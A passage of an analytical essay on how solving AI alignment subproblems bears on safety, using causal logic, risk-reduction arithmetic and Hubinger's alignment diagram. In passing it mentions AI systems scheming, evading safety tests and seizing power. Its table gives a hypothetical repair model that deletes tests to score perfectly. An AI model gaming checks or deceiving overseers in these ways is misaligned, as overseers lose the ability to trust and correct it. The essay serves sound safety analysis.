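# Necessary, Sufficient or Sometimes Useful: What Solving an Alignment Subproblem Would Do for AI Safety

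## What do "sufficient", "necessary" and "useful in some worlds" mean for a subproblem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers people's misuse of AI and AI's effects on society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists loss of human control among the malfunctions. It also reports that safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often tell a test from real use. Researchers usually divide a problem this large into subproblems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, divides the work into specifying what a system is for, building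 it, and verifying that it meets the specification.

A subproblem is a narrowly stated research problem that someone proposes solving to help make advanced AI safe. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. Researchers seeking money or people for a subproblem tend to justify the work in one of three ways. They may hold that a solution is sufficient (with it, AI is safe), necessary (without it, AI is not safe), or useful in some worlds (it helps if the facts turn out a certain way). These claims are easy to confuse in conversation, but each needs its own argument, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others.

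### Worlds, paths and the target outcome

Each claim assumes a target outcome that counts as "safe", such as no loss of human control over AI. Each also covers a range of worlds. A world is one way the facts could be, including how hard alignment is and how developers behave.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, separates these two kinds of fact in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. The "problem profile" consists of technical facts that nobody chooses, such as which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, or how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to humans. The "competence profile" is civilization's capacity to respond. It depends mainly on progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when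 safety requires it.

A path is a plan or course of events that could lead to the target outcome. A bypass is a path that leads there without a solution to the subproblem.

### Three claims and their counterexamples

Infection with the tuberculosis bacterium is necessary but not sufficient for developing tuberculosis. As Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, nobody develops the disease without the bacterium, but the infection can stay latent in a person whose immune system controls it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) describes the opposite case in *Causes and Conditions*. In a cricket match, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so each was sufficient for defeat but not necessary.

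A condition can also be both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only those people born within the sound of the Bow Bells. A condition can also be neither and still be useful. A spare tire does not guarantee that a driver arrives, since the engine may fail, and most drivers arrive without using it. But on a trip with a puncture, having a spare determines whether the driver arrives, provided that the driver can change a wheel.

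The exact definitions compare two outcomes in each world. Let T(w, 1) be the outcome in world w if researchers solve the subproblem in time and developers use the solution. Let T(w, 0) be the outcome in the same world if they do not, with everything else unchanged. Each is 1 if the target outcome occurs and 0 otherwise.

- A solution is sufficient if T(w, 1) = 1 for every world w. Every world with a used solution is safe.
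- A solution is necessary if T(w, 0) = 0 for every world w. No world is safe without one.
- A solution is useful in some worlds if T(w, 1) = 1 and T(w, 0) = 0 for at least one world w. There the solution turns an unsafe outcome into a safe one.

"Every world" means every world that the stated assumptions allow. These worlds come in four kinds, depending on what happens with and without the solution.

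| With a used solution | Without one | Bearing on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Makes the solution useful; compatible with sufficiency and necessity |
| Safe | Safe | Refutes necessity |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Refutes sufficiency |
| Unsafe | Safe | Refutes both: the solution backfires |

A solution might backfire, for instance by making a developer confident enough to deploy a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

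Under these definitions, a solution can be sufficient or necessary and still make no difference. If AI turns out safe in every world whatever researchers do, every solution is "sufficient", and if every world ends in disaster regardless, every solution is "necessary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the textbook reading of "if", any truth is a necessary condition for every statement and any falsehood is a sufficient one. An argument for either strict claim therefore also needs some reason to think that at least one world is safe with the solution and unsafe without it.

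Comparing the same world with and without the solution also helps us avoid mistaking a sign of safety for its cause. Suppose that every world in which researchers learn to read the internal workings of AI systems is safe. The achievement might make those worlds safe, or it might be a sign of a careful civilization that would have been safe anyway. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which the seminars Lambert attends are good. Lambert's contributions might make them good, or Lambert might hardly speak but have a knack for picking good seminars. Lambert's attendance is a reason to expect a good seminar in both cases, but it makes the seminar good only in the first. A funder wants a solution that causes safety, but nobody ever observes both T(w, 1) and T(w, 0), because the subproblem is either solved or not in the history that actually happens.

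Loose wording can hide whether a solution is being called necessary or sufficient. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as holding that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved. Großmann takes this to imply that development can safely resume afterwards, which would make a solution sufficient. Taken literally, the institute's sentence supports the weaker claim that going ahead without a solution is unreasonable. That is close to saying a solution is necessary, and it leaves open what else safety would require.

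### Parts of packages: Mackie's INUS condition

Most things that people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. For example, experts might find that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. The short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together enough for a fire, but the other two conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

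In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P when

P ↔ (A ∧ X) ∨ Y,

where neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone. X is the rest of A's package, and Y stands for all the other packages that would produce the same result.

For an alignment subproblem, P might be "humans keep control over AI", and A might be the use of a method for detecting hidden aims in AI systems. X would include developers who test every system with the method, hold back those that fail, and can fix the problems they find. Y would include a lasting international halt to the most dangerous AI development, and the lucky case in which ordinary training produces trustworthy systems.

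By this formula, the outcome is safe with the solution if X or Y holds, and without it only if Y holds (assuming that no package in Y also contains the solution). So the solution decides the outcome in exactly those worlds where X holds and Y fails, and the probability of those worlds determines how much risk it removes. Because X alone is not sufficient, at least one such world exists, so an INUS condition of this kind is always useful in some worlds.

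The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes the strict claims as limiting cases of the same formula. Without X, the formula becomes P ↔ A ∨ Y, which makes A sufficient, and without Y, it becomes P ↔ A ∧ X, which makes A necessary. A solution is therefore sufficient if nothing else has to go right, and necessary if every package that works includes it. Both claims are hard to believe for a typical alignment subproblem.

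Besides solving X, something else almost always has to go right. A method for detecting hidden aims does not remove them, and a reckless developer may not use a method that does. Großmann adds that properties of single systems may not carry over to groups. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues that Großmann cites, organizations of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria, although the underlying models had all been trained to follow the same written principles. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Großmann concedes, no study of this kind shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

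There are many alternative routes to safety. Carlsmith counts both controlling an AI system's motivations and restricting its options as progress in safety, and enough of one may make up for a shortage of the other. Mackie allowed for such substitution, since the "necessary" in INUS means only that the rest of the package fails without the part, and some other part might have filled the gap. Showing that a safety plan fails without a certain solution therefore establishes that the solution is not redundant in that plan, but leaves open whether a different technique could replace it.

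Which packages count also depends on what the speaker holds fixed, which Mackie calls the causal field. If "What causes influenza?" is about human beings in general, the virus is part of the answer. If it is about people already exposed to the virus, the answer must explain why only some of them fall ill. Similarly, if we assume that some developer will build superintelligent AI, we remove "nobody builds it" from Y, and a subproblem that was one useful part among many may become necessary. The research is the same, so the stronger claim depends entirely on the assumption, which therefore needs a defense.

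Being necessary does not set a subproblem apart, because other subproblems may be necessary too. *The causal pie model*, which applies the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's ideas to biology, gives the example of lights at home that need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the lights don't work, so each of the five is "100% causative" and the total is 500%. Similarly, five research groups could each truthfully say that safety depends entirely on their own subproblem.

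### How the target outcome changes the claim

Whether solving a subproblem is necessary or sufficient depends on the target outcome as well as the range of worlds. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* splits the target into two goals. "Safety", defined narrowly, means avoiding a loss of control in which AI systems seize power against the intentions of their users and designers and become the dominant actors on the planet. "Benefits" means access to the main good things that superintelligent AI (AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task) could do. Carlsmith calls achieving both goals "victory" and achieving Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", which Carlsmith would accept if necessary.

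There are three ways to end up with Safety, and they differ in what people build and what they can do with it.

| Way of not failing | Do developers build superintelligent agents? | Can people safely draw on the agents' main beneficial capabilities? | Do people get the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | There are no such agents | Only by other means |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks | Only by other means |
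| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "other means" include AI that does not act as an agent, AI with narrow or uneven abilities, and enhanced human cognition, perhaps through high-fidelity emulations of human brains. These alternatives may be slower or more expensive.

Getting superintelligent agents to use their full abilities safely on people's behalf is, by definition, necessary for solving the alignment problem. It is necessary for victory only if the other means fail to deliver comparable benefits, and it is unnecessary for Safety alone, because people can avoid the catastrophe by not building the agents. A researcher who calls this subproblem indispensable and a critic who calls it optional may agree about every fact and have different targets in mind. Some popular subproblems may not be necessary even for solving the alignment problem, the most demanding of these targets.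 Carlsmith's definition of solving it requires safe access to the agents' capabilities but does not specify what their motivations must be, so anyone who thinks that shaping those motivations is necessary still has to argue for it.

Every world that meets a stricter target also meets a looser one. Anything necessary for the looser target is therefore necessary for the stricter one, and anything sufficient for the stricter target is sufficient for the looser one. Neither inference works in reverse. Raising the target thus makes necessity easier to establish and sufficiency harder. Usefulness follows no such rule. A solution that averts a catastrophe may do nothing to secure the benefits, and one that secures the benefits may do so in worlds where no catastrophe would have happened anyway.

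Whether a solution is necessary also depends on the period the target covers. The world is currently avoiding the alignment problem, in Carlsmith's sense, because nobody has yet built superintelligent agents. A solution may well be unnecessary for preventing loss of control this year, but avoidance can prevent it permanently only if restraint lasts, which depends on what rivals do.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country whose rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of risk by rushing. A country whose rival rushes has reason to rush as well, since it expects to be the safer of the two. With such payoffs, mutual restraint and a mutual race can both be stable, so the same technical facts can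 lead to a world where the bypass is open or one where it is closed. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that "nobody will ever hold back" is a prediction about behavior and cannot simply be assumed in a technical argument.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as losing control. Carlsmith excludes cases in which humans voluntarily hand power to AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes both "active" loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, where people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A technique that reliably stopped AI systems from seizing power might be sufficient for Carlsmith's target but not for preventing passive loss of control, because obedient systems can still make decisions that nobody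 understands.

Großmann's case against sufficiency concerns a broader target still, "societal safety". One of its examples is predictive policing. Police record more crime where they patrol more, the records lead to more patrols in the same place, and this loop can run away even if the records are accurate wherever police are present. This is a real harm, and aligning a single model would not necessarily prevent it. A defender of alignment can answer that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann replies that nobody can identify in advance which effects will grow into catastrophes. That is a good reason to doubt confident claims that alignment is sufficient to avoid all catastrophes. But the policing example does not refute the narrower claim that aligned systems would not seize power, because a counterexample to that claim would have to be a world in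 which aligned systems do seize power.

### Solved on paper, or solved in time and used

The definitions above count a subproblem as solved only if the solution arrives in time and developers use it. In research proposals, "solved" often means only that somebody knows a method that works. By that weaker standard, solving even the whole alignment problem might not be enough. Carlsmith describes several ways in which one developer could gain safe access to superintelligence too late to prevent an imminent loss of control. A rogue AI system may already be loose. The careful developer may hold too small a share of the world's power compared with less cautious ones. Or the method may carry too high an "alignment tax", the extra time and resources that safety requires, to remain competitive in a continuing race. Developers may also know how to build a system safely and choose an unsafe method anyway.

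Using a method requires knowing it. So if merely knowing a method were sufficient for safety, using it in time would be sufficient too, and if using it in time is necessary, so is knowing it. The converses don't hold. For example, a method might guarantee safety wherever developers apply it, but publishing it would not guarantee safety, because developers might not apply it.

In the INUS formula, adoption can be part of either A or X. If A means "someone knows the method", then timing, cost and developers' willingness to use it belong to X, along with the other things that have to go right. If A means "developers used the method in time", then A already includes them, and the claim that A is sufficient sounds more plausible because it assumes more. But a research team that succeeds delivers only the knowledge. Even if using the method in time would be sufficient, anyone estimating the value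 of funding that team must also estimate how likely developers are to use the method in time once it is known.

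## How much risk does a solution remove under each claim?

The gain from solving a subproblem is the probability of the target outcome with a solution minus its probability without one:

Δ = p1 − p0.

p1 is the probability of safety if researchers solve the subproblem in time and developers use the solution, and p0 is the probability of safety if they do not. Over the same set of worlds, p1 is the total probability of those where T(w, 1) = 1, and p0 is the total probability of those where T(w, 0) = 1. Since risk is one minus the probability of safety, Δ = p1 − p0 is also the amount of risk that a solution removes.

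Nuclear regulators have long ranked safety problems in a similar way. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised many new safety issues, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that their point system was too subjective to rank them. They replaced it with scores based on estimated risk reduction, according to the NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures*. Andrews, Gallucci and colleagues describe the calculation in *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development*. The analyst subtracts the risk expected after plants adopt a particular fix from the risk before it, then multiplies the difference by the number of reactors affected and their average remaining life.

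For better training of plant staff, the best estimate was 150,000 man-rem of public radiation dose avoided (one man-rem is one person's exposure to one rem), with bounds of zero and 23 million. The analysts accepted this range because they wanted only to decide which issues deserved further study, and they spent just two or three weeks of staff time on each. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI catastrophes happen, so estimates of Δ for alignment subproblems deserve even less trust as numbers, but they are still useful for working out what a claim implies.

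### Intervention and observation

The probabilities p1 and p0 describe what would happen if we could set the solution to "used" or "not used" and change nothing else. They are different from the share of safe outcomes among worlds that happen to have a solution. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, illustrate the difference with invented data about a drug. When experimenters assign patients at random, 16 in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. When patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. The drug appears to save lives in the second case because terminal patients avoid it.

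Solving an alignment subproblem can be correlated with safety without causing it. Suppose that civilization is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful civilization solves a certain subproblem with probability 0.8 and ends up safe with probability 0.9. A careless one solves it with probability 0.2 and ends up safe with probability 0.1. If the solution itself has no effect on safety, civilization still ends up safe in 74% of worlds with a solution and 26% of worlds without one, so the solution appears to raise the chance of safety by 48 percentage points.

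### The gain under each claim

If a solution is sufficient, p1 = 1 and Δ = 1 − p0. The solution removes all the risk that would have remained without it, which may be a lot or very little.

If a solution is necessary, p0 = 0 and Δ = p1. The gain equals the probability that everything else goes right, because otherwise the solution doesn't help.

For a solution that is useful in some worlds, it helps to sort the worlds into groups and ask how likely safety is within each group. Suppose that the solution raises the probability of safety by g in groups that together have probability f, and changes nothing elsewhere. Then Δ = f × g. (In practice, the gain may differ between easier and harder worlds, and g is then an average.)

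All three agree with the INUS formula, where Δ is the probability that the rest of the solution's package is in place and every other package fails.

Some invented numbers show how differently the claims can turn out.

| Claim | Safety with the solution (p1) | Safety without it (p0) | Gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Necessary | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Useful in 30% of worlds, with a gain of 0.5 there | p0 + 0.15 | Not fixed by the claim | 0.15 |

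The necessary solution removes the least risk, even though "there is no safety without it" sounds like the strongest reason to fund something. Disaster is certain without the solution and still 90% likely with it, so the solution removes 10 percentage points of risk. The solution that merely helps in some worlds removes 15 percentage points.

This ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. If everything else were 90% likely to go right, the necessary solution would reduce risk by 0.9, more than either of the others. If the world were 95% likely to be safe anyway, the sufficient solution would reduce risk by only 0.05.

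The top two rows also cannot describe two subproblems in the same set of worlds. In one row, safety has a probability of 0.6 even without the sufficient solution, so its overall probability is at least 0.6. In the other, safety requires the necessary solution and has a probability of only 0.1 with it, so its overall probability is at most 0.1. The rows are better read as the beliefs of different researchers, who disagree about both how dangerous the situation is and what solving their subproblems would do.

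### From a solution to a project

The 0.4 for the sufficient solution assumes that developers use it. Suppose that researchers find the method but developers adopt it with probability only 0.5. If adoption is unrelated to whether the world would have been safe anyway, the probability of safety once the method is known is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

and the gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If adoption fell below 25%, the sufficient solution would be worth less than the necessary one in the table.

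Adoption is probably related to how safe the world would have been without the method, because cautious developers are more likely to adopt a safety method and less likely to cause a catastrophe without it. In the worst case, developers adopt the method only in worlds among the 60% that were already safe, and the gain is zero. In the best case, they adopt it in all of the 40% that were unsafe, and the gain stays at 0.4. A funder therefore can't learn much from an average adoption rate without some idea of who the adopters will be.

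A funder also buys only a better chance of a solution. The value of a project is roughly

(chance of a solution with the project − chance without it) × Δ.

The subtraction accounts for the possibility that someone else would solve the subproblem anyway. The formula also assumes that a solution is worth about as much in the worlds where the project determines whether the subproblem gets solved as it is on average.

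Suppose each of three projects raises the chance of finding a solution by 5 percentage points, and the gains from each solution already allow for imperfect adoption. The project on the sufficient solution then raises the probability of safety by 1 percentage point, because finding that solution would raise it by 0.2. The project on the necessary solution raises it by 0.5 points, and the project on the solution that helps in some worlds raises it by 0.75 points. But a problem whose solution would be sufficient for safety is likely to be hard. If the same money raised the chance of finding that solution by only 1 point, the project would raise the probability of safety by 0.2 points, the least of the three.

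### Two consistency checks

Someone who makes a strict claim usually also has opinions about how likely researchers are to solve the subproblem and how likely AI is to turn out safe. The claim limits which combinations of these opinions are consistent.

If a solution is necessary, every safe world contains a used solution. The safe worlds are then a subset of the solved ones, so

P(safe) ≤ P(solved).

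If a solution is sufficient, every world with a used solution is safe. The solved worlds are then a subset of the safe ones, so

P(safe) ≥ P(solved).

Suppose a researcher calls a solution necessary, thinks there is a 20% chance of finding it in time, and thinks AI is 70% likely to turn out safe. These beliefs contradict each other. Even if AI is always safe when the solution is found, that accounts for only 20 of the 70 percentage points, which leaves at least a 50% chance that AI turns out safe through some bypass. The researcher must give up the necessity claim or change one of the numbers.

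The same figures limit the gain. Those safe worlds without a solution all count toward p0, so p0 is at least 0.5 and Δ is at most 0.5. In general, p0 is at least P(safe) − P(solved). The figures of a confident optimist who expects the subproblem to stay unsolved imply that a bypass usually works, so the optimist cannot also think that solving the subproblem would remove most of the risk we would face if every bypass failed.

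The necessity check is stricter when several subproblems are necessary, because the probability of safety cannot exceed the chance of solving all of them. Suppose safety requires solving five subproblems, each with an independent 60% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all five, and so the upper limit on the probability of safety, is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If success on one makes success on the others more likely, the limit can be as high as 60%.

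In a sufficiency claim, "solved" has to mean that developers use the solution. A researcher who gives a 50% chance that somebody finds a sufficient method and a 30% chance that AI turns out safe may expect developers to ignore the method. But if the 50% already includes use in time, the estimates imply at least a 20% chance that developers use the method and AI is still unsafe, so the method is not sufficient. The necessity check works whether "solved" means found or used, because developers can only use a method that somebody has found.

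The checks can show that someone's beliefs contradict each other, but beliefs that pass may still be wrong. For example, a solution that makes no difference to safety passes the necessity check whenever researchers are more likely to solve the subproblem than the world is to be safe.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Strict necessity and sufficiency are all-or-nothing, but both have versions that come in degrees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these versions in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), partly with lawsuits in mind, since a court may have to decide whether a defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage. The three quantities apply to an alignment subproblem as follows.

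- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a safe world with a used solution would have been unsafe without it.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an unsafe world without a solution would have been safe with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, over all worlds, that the outcome is safe with the solution and unsafe without it.

PN applies to worlds that had the solution and turned out safe, and PS applies to worlds that lacked it and turned out unsafe. Tian and Pearl show that PN = Δ / p1 and PS = Δ / (1 − p0) if the solution never makes a safe world unsafe and its arrival is unrelated to what kind of world it is.

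For the sufficient solution in the table, PS is 1 and PN is 0.4. The solution would prevent every disaster, but 60% of the worlds where developers use it would have been fine without it. For the necessary solution, PN is 1 and PS is only 0.1. The solution deserves full credit if things go well, but it would prevent only one in ten disasters. A high PN therefore helps a historian assign credit for a success, but someone choosing what to fund also needs to know how likely success is.

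PNS is closest to the gain from solving. Worlds that are safe with the solution consist of those that are safe only with it and those that are safe either way. Worlds that are safe without the solution consist of those that are safe only without it and those that are safe either way. Subtracting p0 from p1 cancels the worlds that are safe either way, so

Δ = P(safe only with the solution) − P(safe only without it).

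The first term is PNS, the probability that the outcome would be good with the solution and bad without it. The second is the probability of the reverse. If the second term is zero, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then Δ equals PNS.

Without that assumption, the same gain can arise in very different ways. Suppose that p1 = 0.75 and p0 = 0.6, so that Δ = 0.15. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, PNS is at least Δ and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0, so here it lies between 0.15 and 0.4. At the lower end, the solution rescues 15% of worlds and ruins none. At the upper end, it rescues 40% and ruins 25%. To distinguish these cases, one would have to know how the solution works. Even a perfect experiment on many copies of our world could not do so by counting safe outcomes, because no copy would show what happens both with and without the solution.

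### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide which part of a system to improve. In 1969, the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed measuring a part's importance by how fast the system's reliability changes as the part becomes more reliable. Marvin Rausand, in *Component Importance*, shows that this rate, called Birnbaum importance, equals the system's reliability when the part works minus its reliability when the part has failed. If "the part works" means developers use a solution, and "the system works" means AI is safe, then Birnbaum importance is Δ.

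In one of Rausand's examples, a three-part system works if part 1 and at least one of parts 2 and 3 work. Part 3 decides the outcome only when part 1 works and part 2 fails, so if the parts are independent, its importance is r1 × (1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the reliabilities of parts 1 and 2. For AI, part 1 could be developers who hold back dangerous systems, and parts 2 and 3 could be two methods for detecting such systems. If developers hold back with probability 0.5 and the first detection method works with probability 0.6, a working second method adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the probability of safety.

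How the parts of a system combine determines which one to improve. Suppose two independent parts work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. If the system needs both, each part's importance equals the probability that the other works, which is 0.9 for the weaker part and 0.5 for the stronger. If either part is enough, each part's importance equals the probability that the other fails, which is 0.1 for the weaker part and 0.5 for the stronger.

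These scores include what a part already contributes, but a funder can only add what is missing. Rausand's "improvement potential" corrects for this by multiplying Birnbaum importance by the probability that the part fails. When the system needs both parts, perfecting the weak one adds 0.45 to the probability that the system works, and perfecting the strong one adds 0.05. When either part is enough, perfecting either one adds 0.05, because it removes the 0.05 chance that both fail. Rausand's "credible improvement potential" replaces the perfect part with the best one that engineers could realistically build. This is the same calculation as the value of a project above.

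Necessary subproblems therefore become more valuable as researchers solve the others. Suppose there are five independent necessary subproblems, each 60% likely to be solved, and nothing else can go wrong. Solving one rather than leaving it unsolved then raises the probability of safety by 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Once researchers have solved the other four, solving the last raises it by 1. When subproblems are instead alternative routes to safety, each solution makes the next less valuable.

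*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced two further measures for nuclear plants, which engineers usually express as ratios. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if a feature were perfect, and it helps engineers choose which features to improve. If perfecting a feature would cut the risk from 0.01 to 0.005, its risk reduction worth is 2. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the feature had failed divided by the present risk, and it helps engineers choose which features to maintain.

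*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Bašić and Samanta, 2018) considers a system that needs two parts, each of which fails with probability 0.01, so the risk of system failure is about 0.02. Making one part perfect halves the risk, and this factor of 2 is the part's "risk reduction worth". Removing the part makes failure certain, which multiplies the risk by about 50, its "risk achievement worth". The argument that safety collapses without a certain solution resembles the factor of 50, but the benefit of providing the solution resembles the factor of 2, because the other part can still fail.

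A ratio, however, doesn't show how much risk a solution removes. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 40% and cutting it from 0.02% to 0.01% both have a risk reduction worth of 2, though the first removes 4,000 times as much risk. A sufficient solution leaves no risk, so the ratio would require dividing by zero, however large or small the original risk was. Vrbanić and colleagues note that the measure can also be expressed as a difference, the present risk minus the risk with a perfect feature. This difference equals the improvement potential and is better for comparing subproblems.

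Vrbanić and colleagues also compare two ways of halving a 10% risk of failure. One is to halve the failure rate of the only safety feature, and the other is to add a backup that itself fails half the time. Either way the risk falls to 5%, but losing the original feature would then multiply the risk by 20 without the backup and by 10 with it. A mediocre backup may therefore be worth as much as a large improvement to the favored method.

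The backup halves the risk only if its failures are independent of the original feature's. That is doubtful for alignment, because an AI system that can deceive one kind of test may also deceive another, and a developer in a hurry may skip every safeguard. Rausand points out that defining Birnbaum's measure as a rate of change does not work for dependent parts, although engineers sometimes still use the difference between the system's reliability when the part works and when it has failed. For AI, using this difference means estimating p1 and p0 directly, including the effect of anything that would make several safeguards fail together.

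### Solutions that raise risk

Standard importance measures assume that making a part work never makes the system fail. A solution that can backfire violates this assumption, and Δ is negative if the solution is more likely to cause failure than to prevent it.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that partial progress on alignment can push society into a "dangerous valley". If an AI system is badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, releasing it is fairly safe. In between, releasing the system may benefit the developer but harm society overall, because the developer receives much of the profit and bears only part of the harm.

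Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe. Release benefits the developer if the risk is below 10%. Society as a whole would gain 20 units and lose 2,000, so it benefits only if the risk is below 1%. The system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if released, so the developer holds it back. Then researchers find a technique that cuts the risk to 5%. The developer releases the system, and the probability that it causes a catastrophe rises from zero to 5%, so Δ = −0.05.

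A technique that cut the risk to 0.5% would bring society out of the valley, since the benefits of release would then outweigh the expected harm. But if the target outcome is defined only in terms of catastrophes, even this technique has a Δ slightly below zero.

The result depends on whether the developer would have held back without the technique. If it would have released the system at a 20% risk anyway, perhaps for fear of a rival, the technique cuts the risk from 20% to 5% and Δ is +0.15. With these numbers, the technique lowers the risk on balance if the chance of release without it is more than one in four. The argument is therefore strongest where developers are fairly cautious and weakest where they are racing recklessly. It also assumes that developers can judge the risk reasonably well, although Guest and colleagues note that a developer who misjudges it might enter the valley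 without knowing it.

Guest and colleagues also worry that alignment work can create a false sense of security. They suggest the world may have benefited because Microsoft did not do more to align its Bing chatbot, Sydney, before release. The chatbot's blatant misbehavior made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm, and methods that would have hidden the problem might not have worked on more capable systems. This is harder to assess than the valley, because it depends on what people would have believed and done if the chatbot had behaved well.

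Neither argument shows that alignment research raises risk overall. Guest and colleagues expect it to be highly beneficial if institutions take precautions, such as licensing rules that let regulators block releases too risky for society.

Reliability engineers have studied systems where repairs can do harm. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, split a part's importance into the probability that its failure would make the system fail and the probability that its repair would. They add the two to find how often the part is critical in either direction. Someone deciding whether to provide a solution has to subtract the second from the first instead, which gives Δ. For parts whose repair can do harm, Andrews and Beeson recommend repairing other parts first, or making the conditions in which the repair does harm less likely, rather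 than making those parts less reliable.

For AI, this could mean setting up a licensing system before a technique makes risky systems attractive to release. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.15, the solution might rescue 40% of worlds and ruin 25%. If licensing prevented all of that harm and changed nothing else, the gain would be 0.4.

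## How is sufficiency argued by dividing alignment into parts?

A researcher who doubts that any single solution would make AI safe may still argue that a certain set of solutions would. The argument divides alignment into parts, P1 to Pn, and defines them so that

P1 ∧ P2 ∧ … ∧ Pn → alignment.

If the definitions support this implication, then solving every part is sufficient as a matter of logic. (A safety case also argues for sufficiency, but from evidence about a particular system.)

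Researchers can easily divide alignment into parts that are jointly sufficient without learning anything. For example, "stop AI systems from lying" and "prevent every other kind of misbehavior" together imply alignment, but the second part contains nearly all of the work. A division helps only if researchers can make progress on the parts separately.

Solving all the parts may guarantee alignment without any one part being sufficient or necessary. In INUS terms, the parts together are one set of conditions that produces alignment, and other sets may produce it too. Suppose solving three parts together guarantees safety. Researchers have a 50% chance of solving each of the first two, and there is a 40% chance that AI turns out safe some other way. If these chances are independent, solving the third part raises the probability of safety by only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

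### Hubinger's diagram

One well-known division is between outer and inner alignment. Roughly, outer alignment means that training rewards the right thing, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues what training rewards. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) connects these two problems to several others in a diagram. Each arrow is an implication, so solving the problems at its tail also solves the problem at its head.

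The definitions refer to two kinds of objective. Developers train a model to score well on a "base objective", such as a reward function. The model's "behavioral objective" is what it appears to pursue, judging by its behavior, and may differ from the base objective.

The diagram ends with "impact alignment", which means that an AI system takes no actions we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The table defines the other parts and illustrates them with a hypothetical AI system trained to repair software.

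| Part | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Every model that scores perfectly on the base objective is intent aligned | The reward is for passing tests, and a model can score perfectly by deleting the tests |
| Objective robustness | Perfect pursuit of the behavioral objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective | The reward is for real repairs, but the model has learned to stop users from complaining, which went along with repairs in training |
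| Inner alignment | The same, for the goal of an optimizer that has formed inside the model | The model contains a planner that searches for ways to stop complaints |
| Intent alignment | Perfect pursuit of the behavioral objective would do nothing that humans judge to be bad | Any of the failures above |
| Capability robustness | The model pursues its behavioral objective well, even in situations unlike its training | The model tries to repair an unfamiliar program and wipes the customers' data by mistake |

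Intent alignment usually means that an AI system is trying to do what its overseers want. Hubinger defines it more precisely, in terms of what the system would do if it never made mistakes.

The diagram has three arrows:

1. Inner alignment → objective robustness. If the model contains an optimizer, its behavior should reflect the optimizer's goal. So if that goal fits the base objective, the behavioral objective does too.
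2. Outer alignment ∧ objective robustness → intent alignment. The base objective captures what humans want, and the behavioral objective fits the base objective, so the behavioral objective fits what humans want.
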